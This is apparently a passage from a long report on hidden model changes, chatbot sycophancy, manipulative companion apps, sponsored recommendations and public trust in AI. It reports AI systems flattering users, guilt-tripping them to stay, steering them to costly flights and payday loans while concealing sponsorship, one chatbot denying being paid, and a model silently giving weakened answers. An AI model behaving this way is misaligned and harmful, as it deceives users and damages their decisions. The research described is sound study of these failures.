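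OpenAI had a stronger case for switching than for not telling users. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) says that mental health experts guided the change, which was meant to calm conversations and direct people to help in a crisis. A notice might conceivably make a distressed person feel that ChatGPT had handed them over to someone else. But without one, a user who wanted help with a sad scene in a novel would see only that the tone had changed, and might needlessly rewrite their prompt.

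| Change | What happened to the request | Where the company disclosed it | Notice with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 router, August 2025 | One of several models answered | Launch post and system card | Not clearly, though Altman promised one |
| ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 | Another model answered sensitive messages | Advance announcement | Only if the user asked |
| Fable 5's safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and distillation | An older model answered | Launch post and system card | Yes |
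| Fable 5's limit on frontier development, June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 gave less effective help | System card | No |
| The same limit after the reversal | An older model answered | Revised system card | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic had published something about each of these changes before the complaints began, so publishing information was not enough to prevent disputes. Three of the changes caused disputes, and in each case the company eventually offered or promised more information about individual answers.

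### Effects of disclosure on adoption

Hidden differences in quality can put people off good products as well as bad ones. Economists call this the market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose an AI tool costs $20 a month, and a good one is worth $35 to a buyer while a poor one is worth nothing. If half of the tools on sale are poor and buyers can't tell which, a tool is worth $17.50 on average, so a careful buyer won't buy any of them and the makers of good tools lose customers too.

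Even partial disclosure can change this. If a published test exposes half of the poor tools, two-thirds of the remaining tools are good. A remaining tool is then worth about $23 on average, so it makes sense to buy one.

Erlei and colleagues tested this idea in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into a Market for Lemons?*, a paper presented at the 2026 CHI conference. In the experiment, participants decided whether to use AI systems in a simulated market. The researchers varied how many systems were low quality and how much participants were told about them, then compared participants' choices with those of an ideally rational buyer. Missing information about quality discouraged people from adopting AI, and partial disclosure could improve their decisions.

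A simulated market leaves out habit, brand loyalty and the lack of good alternatives, so real customers may be slower to leave. Still, the result is consistent with the worry about Fable 5 that a researcher who can't tell full-strength answers from weakened ones may stop using the model for her whole field and lose the good answers as well.

### Published rules on refusing openly

Both companies have published rules for how their models should behave when they don't do everything a user asks. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude may decline all or part of a task and doesn't always have to give a reason. But it should be open about declining and shouldn't pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best effort. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

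The original Fable 5 restriction gave users the kind of answer this rule is meant to prevent. Users need to know whether to look for help elsewhere, regardless of whether Claude or Anthropic decided on the restriction. Anthropic could have argued that it had not broken the rule, because the constitution governs Claude's own decisions and the company had made this one.

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, ChatGPT should by default not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Naming the active model when a user asks is consistent with the ban on false statements. Whether an unannounced switch withholds something material depends on how much the choice of model matters to that user, and it clearly mattered to the subscribers who were paying to use GPT-4o.

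Users mostly have to trust that a company follows such rules. After the reversal, Anthropic promised users a notice whenever the Fable 5 safeguard affected a request, but they can't check that it does this. Suppose the programmer believes there is a 10% chance that her provider still secretly weakens 10% of requests in her field. There is then about a 5% chance that a weak answer without a notice was restricted. That is far below 36%, but it would be zero only if she fully believed the promise.

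## Flattery, emotional pressure and advertising in chatbots

Manipulative product behaviour steers people in ways they don't notice or wouldn't endorse, often to serve the company. It can do this with answers they like, whereas an answer the company has secretly weakened may at least disappoint them. Suppose the shop owner tells her chatbot that she refused a loyal customer a refund, and asks whether she was right. If it says she was, she may trust it more from then on, even if it would have praised the opposite decision just as warmly.

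Manipulation might seem certain to lower trust, but people can only hold it against a product if they notice it. If a share n of users notice a tactic and lose v points of trust on average, while the others gain u points because they like the result, average trust changes by

(1 − n) × u − n × v

If flattery raises trust by u among users who don't notice it and lowers trust by v among those who do, average trust falls only when the share of users who notice is greater than u / (u + v). With invented values of 0.4 points for u and 1.2 points for v, average trust falls if more than a quarter of users notice. If only one in ten notices, average trust rises by 0.24 points, and the flattering chatbot would look more trustworthy in a survey than an honest one.

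### How training can reward flattery

Companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Companies then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer an answer partly because it agrees with them, the training rewards sycophancy along with accuracy.

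Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two answers to the refund question are equally good, except that one takes the shop owner's side, and people prefer that one 55% of the time. The standard way to score the answers makes the difference between them the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training that seeks high scores while keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour would, if it fully succeeded, multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by

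e^(difference in score / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. With a β of 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times. A chatbot that took the user's side half the time before training would do so 88% of the time afterwards, although people had preferred this only 55% of the time.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT overly flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The flattery was probably easier to recognise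 once people could see the same praise in each other's screenshots.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people to measure how often models side with users. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The study used models available in mid-2025, so current rates may differ.

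Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

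The table shows the estimated effect of the supportive reply compared with the critical one, in points on scales of about seven points.

| | Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from an AI or a person (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
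| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who received support trusted the adviser more and were more eager to use it again, but were less willing to repair the relationship. Some also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

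Few participants seem to have noticed that the model was flattering them. Participants called the supportive model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In the experiment that varied the stated source, people who considered the adviser more objective were also more influenced by its support. Jones and colleagues similarly found that LLM advisers were more persuasive when they opened with flattery.

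Every participant got either support or disapproval, so some of the gap in trust may come from people disliking a chatbot that told them they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if one accepts the forum's verdict.

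### Replies to people who say goodbye

Some chatbots use flattery, which gives people a reason to come back, and other tactics meant to stop them leaving. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of support, and many earn more from advertising or subscriptions if people use them for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

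The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. They recorded 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. By this standard, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

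To test whether the tactics worked, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read one of the same replies from an invented app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
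|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |

All five tactics kept people chatting for longer, but the begging and the pretended force also provoked a strong backlash. The hint kept people chatting six times as long as a neutral goodbye did, and it didn't make readers more likely to quit. Readers rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they recognised the tactic at least partly, but they didn't seem to mind it much. In the formula, v, the trust lost by people who notice, can therefore be close to zero if a tactic is polite enough.

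Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other tactics, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied after a tactic. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One offered to talk again after eight that evening, although the chatbot had just role-played grabbing them. A company that judged its product by time spent would have counted all these extra messages as success.

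The extra time averaged at most about 80 seconds, and participants had first used the chatbot only minutes before. Chatting for 15 minutes instead of five before the goodbye did not change how well the hint worked, but neither is much like a friendship of several months. The backlash figures also measure only what participants said they would do about an app that didn't exist, and De Freitas and colleagues did not measure trust.

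### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

In a longer experiment on people's relationship with ChatGPT, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The experiment included no deliberate attempt to keep them chatting. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

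In every version of the chatbot, people who used it more each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the version but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.

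Randomly assigning people to have personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with letting them choose their topics, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

In an exploratory analysis, participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. Their trust may have led to dependence, or an inclination to get attached may have caused both. Either way, a company cannot assume that it is serving its heaviest users well just because they trust its chatbot.

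### Advertisements that look like advice

Advertising gives a company a more direct reason to steer an answer. Suppose the shop owner asks for a card reader that suits a small shop, and the chatbot recommends one whose maker has paid for the mention. The recommendation may be good, but it may also be biased, and she can't take that into account unless she knows about the payment.

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertised products into its answers. It guessed users' interests and personality from their messages and chose products to match. The researchers randomly assigned 179 people to six groups, each combining GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads labelled "Sponsored". Participants did three set tasks and one of their own, then chatted freely for a few minutes. The study later appeared in a journal as *Ads That Talk Back*.

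About half of the people whose chatbot had a label said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it. But between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads remembered seeing products or brands, though many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy.

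Participants gave GPT-4o with unlabelled ads the highest ratings for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, above GPT-4o without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which may have made the answers seem more credible. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings, and many participants described chatbot advertising as manipulative when the researchers asked about it. So the same kind of advertising could raise or lower people's opinion of the chatbot, depending on whether they recognised it.

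Each group had only about 30 people, and each person rated only one chatbot. GPT-3.5 with ads did not get the same favourable ratings. The chatbot inserted an ad whenever it could, about eight times per conversation. A company that inserted ads less often might annoy people less, and its advertising might be harder to detect.

Participants could not rely on the chatbot to be truthful about its advertising when asked. About 18 asked, and one reported that it had denied being paid and later defended itself with a technicality.

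### How models treat sponsored products

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a company's instructions only encourage them to favour sponsors, rather than telling them to advertise, as Tang and colleagues did. Each of 23 models acted as a travel assistant and had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much.

Of these models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The cheaper flight was the better deal for both groups, although the difference could be a reasonable response to what people can afford.

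In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored, and most models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a user who checked the facts would have found nothing wrong. But when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least likely to push the expensive flight in the first test, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

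The figures for concealment are less certain than those for the recommendations. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify whether a reply hid the sponsorship. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with 12 mostly different models and used three models to classify the same 1,000 replies. One labelled 5% of them as concealing the sponsorship, and the other two labelled 33% and 34%.

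The worst results came from a test in which the user was in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan in 71% of trials. In Maier and colleagues' version of the test, ten freely downloadable models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, although this count was based on keywords and may include a few responses that warned against the loans.

These experiments show that a mild preference in a company's instructions can be enough to bias a model's advice, even if the company never tells the model to deceive anyone. Users never see those instructions. The experiments only test how models respond to such instructions, and no company is known to have given similar ones to ChatGPT or Claude. They also don't measure how many people would follow the recommendations.

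### What users can verify about ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began showing them in February. The ads appear on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI labels them, displays them separately from the answer and promises that they don't influence what ChatGPT says. Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reports that OpenAI picks them based on the topic of the current conversation, not past chats or memories. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that by the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

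*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation of how it selects ads. A language model infers what the user wants from several messages, and advertisers compete in an auction. This system runs separately from the one that writes the answer, so that a fault in the advertising doesn't delay the reply. This design is very different from the chatbot that Tang and colleagues built, and it makes OpenAI's promise more believable.

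A user can see that an ad is labeled, but not whether the answer above it would have been the same without advertising. If ChatGPT recommends a card reader and an ad for the same brand appears underneath, the match may look suspicious, but a question about card readers would naturally lead to both. If the ad is for a different brand, the user still can't rule out that another sponsor influenced the answer.

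Researchers could test the promise that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain brand in 20% of answers normally and in 25% when that brand is advertising. Researchers would need about 1,100 answers from each kind of account to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The accounts would also have to use the same model, since a difference between models could be mistaken for the influence of advertisers. A university could run this test, though it is far too much work for a shop owner. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads on a large scale, which is a separate question from whether the ads affect the answers.

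Even this test would miss some kinds of influence. Longer conversations give a company more chances to show ads, so it could profit from a chatbot that flatters people or keeps them talking, even if the chatbot favours no advertiser. If accounts with and without ads shared a model, the effect would be the same in both. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, raises the question of whether answers on politics might come to favour a party that had paid. It cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI was about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour.

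Users also have to keep up with changes in the rules. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026, and by August it allowed some health and finance ads, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* that the company was also testing display ads in October. These changes don't break the promise about answers, but someone who checked how the ads worked in March would have had an outdated picture by the autumn.

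### Whether knowing about a tactic protects people

Labelling a reply as AI-written may not protect people from unnoticed manipulation, because a label can lower their opinion of a source without making it less influential. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who were told that a reply came from an AI and not a person trusted its ability 0.56 points less and its morals 1.09 points less. Yet the supportive reply shifted their view of the conflict just as much. Participants learned who had written the advice, but not that it was biased in their favour.

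A label that names the tactic should be more useful. The "Sponsored" label in Tang and colleagues' experiment made people more sceptical, but half missed it. Those who used GPT-4o still rated the labelled chatbot as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people could tell that a hint of more to come was somewhat manipulative, but this did not make them want to quit the app.

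General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to help much either. The effects Cheng and colleagues found remained after they adjusted for people's familiarity with AI. But in the earlier version of the paper, they measured familiarity by how many AI models a person had heard of, which is a poor measure of whether someone understands sycophancy. Even Koyuturk and colleagues' lesson on countering sycophancy did not make people's final answers more accurate.

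People seem to be better protected when they have something specific to do. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Across the ten downloadable models, this cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0%. At prices in the middle of the ranges used, a traveller who followed every recommendation would overpay by an average of about $350 without the request and about $8 with it.

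| Added to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| A request to act as an independent adviser | 20.1% |
| A request to ignore instructions that favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| A request for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| A request for a comparison table, then the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% |

The last two requests work partly because they nearly settle the choice. A traveller who cares only about price hardly needs advice, but no single criterion like price settles which therapist to choose or whether to apologise. Maier and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results don't show how many travellers would remember to make these requests. They point out that someone desperate for money can't shop around for a better loan, and they did not test any request that might have stopped the models promoting payday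 lenders.

To check for flattery, the shop owner could describe the dispute as if she were the customer, or describe two shopkeepers without saying which one she is. If the chatbot sides with whoever is asking, she learns that its support is worth little. This would give her information about the answer itself, which a label or general warning does not.

People who learn to resist flattery also need to remain open to support when they deserve it. An experiment could test whether they do by including conflicts in which the user was in the right. Without such conflicts, it couldn't distinguish better judgement from the general resistance that players of LLMimic, the game about model training, seemed to develop.

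### Company rules on engagement and reliance

Users would have less to defend themselves against if companies avoided these tactics. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while caring whether they have other people to turn to.

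OpenAI's Model Spec also has a rule against sycophancy, and in October 2025 the company added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent, and repeated this when it announced the ads. The rule against sycophancy was already in force when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The company admitted that none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

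Outsiders can now run some of these tests. They can use the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues collected to measure how often a model supports someone whom most people think is wrong. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 goodbyes per app to distinguish an app that pressured users to stay in more than half of its replies from one that never did. It is harder to check what a company rewards during training. A company could keep a promise not to optimise for time spent, yet train on ratings from people who enjoy being flattered and still produce a chatbot that people find hard to leave.

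## Public trust while use has grown

The disputes over hidden changes, flattery and advertising happened as many more people started using AI. Over the same years, Americans became more pessimistic about AI's future effect on society, but surveys don't show a clear fall in their trust in its answers.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In it, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. The 2024 question was whether people had ever used a chatbot, and the 2026 question was whether they ever use one. The older wording also counted people who had tried one and stopped, so use probably grew more than these figures show.

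Other surveys mostly show that use has grown too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, although its sample was not random. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between early spring and summer 2026.

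### Four attitudes that surveys mix

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how to convert a recipe to metric units and believes the answer. She also thinks the company will misuse her data, doubts that the government can control it, and expects hospitals to cut staff because of AI. If a pollster asks whether she trusts AI, her reply will depend on which of these she has in mind.

In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans don't trust AI much or at all. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that the share who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. The poll can't show whether this large rise reflects lost faith in AI's answers, in AI companies or in the future.

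Questions about one attitude at a time are more informative. The table shows several that pollsters have repeated, from Gottfried and colleagues, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Attitude | Response | Earlier | Latest | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in answers | Can trust AI's information all or most of the time | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
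| Trust in companies | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Trust in companies | Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | Gallup |
| Confidence in oversight | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) | Gottfried and colleagues |
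| Expectations for society | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) | McClain and Park |
| Expectations for society | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |

### Answers and companies

Trust in AI's answers is low but has hardly changed. How low it looks depends on how surveys ask about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 50% of adults had at least some trust in information from AI, but only 5% had a lot. Someone who thinks AI is right about half the time could reasonably say both that she has some trust in it and that she can't trust it most of the time.

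Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen recently, but at 27% in 2026 it was still higher than in 2023, when it was 21% according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*. The question covers every business that uses AI, not only the companies that build it.

Laughlin tracked net trust in ten AI brands, defined as the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to a peak of about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026. Many people have no view of these brands; for Anthropic, the share is 73%. Only 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that three in five people in Britain weren't fans of the big AI companies.

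### Government oversight

The share of people with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose five points overall, but it fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so people were probably judging who was in power as well as how well the government handled AI.

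Politics also seems to affect opinions of AI itself. Rutgers found that 46% of Americans were confident in AI to act in the public interest, about the same as in late 2024. This stable average concealed a large loss of trust among Democrats, whose confidence had dropped from 56% to 44% while Republicans' had risen from 45% to 56%.

### Expectations for society

The clearest trend is pessimism about AI's effect on society. In the February survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about its effect on them personally, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

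McClain and Park report that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 (38%) and summer 2023 (52%), soon after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 question included a description of AI that later versions left out, but this can't explain the jump because the 2022 survey already used the newer wording.

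Since 2023 the overall figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, but concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026), an August article in Euronews, led with the same June survey, so it doesn't add a second poll to the evidence for rising concern.

Two other pollsters did find that views became more negative in the past year. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of people who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Much of this rise seems to come from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Gallup's figure rose to 39%, about the same as its 40% in 2023.

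Worry about jobs grew faster. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same year. People can expect job losses because they think AI works well, so this worry isn't a sign that they distrust its answers.

### Countries where trust is rising

Trust has declined only in some countries. Laughlin compared net trust in ChatGPT in April 2025 and April 2026 across 15 countries. It rose in 12, including Indonesia (by 11 points), India (9.9) and Brazil (8.2). It fell in Australia (6.5), Canada (3.1) and the United States (1.4), though the American drop is small enough to be sampling error. Trust in Google's Gemini rose in all 15 countries.

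In Japan, use and trust grew together. Levels of trust differ even more between countries. ChatGPT's net trust was 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, compared with 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes people in Southeast Asia as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

More people use AI than are willing to trust it globally, too. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted around the end of 2024. Of those surveyed, 66% used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it.

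### How use and distrust can rise together

One possible explanation is that people mostly use AI when a mistake would do them little harm. Searching for information is the most common use in the February survey (42% of adults), and in the Rutgers survey fewer than one in ten would let AI alone decide on matters such as loans or parole. But 20% of adults get medical advice from chatbots. To test this explanation properly, pollsters would need to ask the same people whether they use AI for each task and how much they trust it to do it.

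People could also use a system they distrust and check what it produces. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it, which is some evidence against this as a full explanation. That share is large given that only about half of adults use chatbots, although some people may have been following AI summaries in search results. The survey doesn't show whether the people who skipped the check were the ones who distrust AI.

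Employers account for part of the growth. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires AI. But personal use, which employers don't require, rose from 45% to 68% of adults. People may feel pressure from elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports a poll in which two in three people in Britain and the United States who distrust AI felt it was being forced on them.

Some people may use AI because they have no convenient alternative. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults read them. None of these surveys included a question about whether users had another good way to do the same task, so this explanation is untested.

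The surveys best support the idea that people distrust something other than AI's answers. Quinnipiac's respondents became more worried about harm and jobs, while their trust in AI's information stayed level. Laughlin found that Americans trust themselves to use AI responsibly, by a net 16 points, but distrust AI companies to do so, by a net 14.

It is also possible that some people are using AI more while others are growing more hostile to it. Most of these polls use a new sample each time, so they can't track individuals. But many people must be doing both, because 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI, close to the 50% of all adults who did.

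### Whether people who use or understand AI trust it more

Frequent users of AI trust its answers more than other people do. In the NORC survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. Annenberg's summer survey of 1,320 adults shows that heavy users don't approve of everything about AI. It defined heavy users as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

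| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. Good experiences may build trust, and people who already trust AI have more reason to use it. Of the non-users Gottfried and colleagues surveyed, 45% said doubts about accuracy were a major reason for not using AI. Other differences between people could also explain the correlation. Trust was higher among people with degrees and high incomes, who may have jobs in which AI is more useful.

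NORC's figures allow a rough check on whether wider use brings wider trust. Between April and November 2025, daily users grew from 14% to 21% of adults, weekly users from 12% to 16% and occasional users from 23% to 26%, while people who never used AI fell from 51% to 38%. If each group had trusted AI as much in April as it did in November, overall trust in April would have been

0.14 × 80% + 0.12 × 73% + 0.23 × 56% + 0.51 × 20% ≈ 43%

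The same calculation for November gives about 51%, so the growth in use alone should have raised trust by about eight points. Quinnipiac found no rise in trust between April 2025 and March 2026, though it asked a more demanding question. New users may be more sceptical than people who started earlier, or something else may have lowered trust while use was raising it.

Surveying the same people over time would help show whether using AI changes their opinion of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys and found no significant change in how many expected AI to harm the country. Its results cover the whole panel, so they don't show whether people who began using AI more became more positive about it. Even if they did, greater use might not be the reason, because a new job, for example, could change both how much a person uses AI and what they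 think of it.

Surveys provide less evidence about understanding, because most ask people to rate their own. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and adults overall got 48%. Better knowledge therefore doesn't explain frequent users' higher trust, at least as this quiz measured it. In experiments and surveys by Tully and colleagues, people who knew more about AI were mostly less keen to use it.

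### Opacity and manipulation as possible causes

None of these surveys isolates opacity or manipulation as the cause of a decline in trust. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 76% said businesses weren't doing enough to be open about their use of AI. That share had risen only three points in a year, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life had risen 11 points.

The timing doesn't fit well either, because most of the rise in concern since 2021 had happened by summer 2023, before the product disputes described in the last two sections. The June 2026 survey began less than two weeks after Anthropic reversed its hidden limit on Claude Fable 5, and concern was only two points higher than a year before. Few people would have experienced that limit directly, since just 6% of adults used Claude in February.

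People in Brazil and Australia use the same ChatGPT, yet trust in it rose in one country and fell in the other. Hidden or manipulative behaviour in the product can't explain that difference by itself, although news coverage of such behaviour might differ between countries. Laughlin notes that the American decline after October 2025 coincided with reports of layoffs, deepfakes, and mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. Because these reports overlapped, the trend alone can't show which of them affected trust.

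An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an accurate account of a hidden product change, an account of layoffs linked to AI, or neither, and then ask separately about their trust in answers, companies, oversight and society. This would show how far each kind of news can lower each kind of trust. To estimate how much of the actual decline the news caused, researchers would also need to know how many people had heard it.

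## Whether falling trust harms people other than the user

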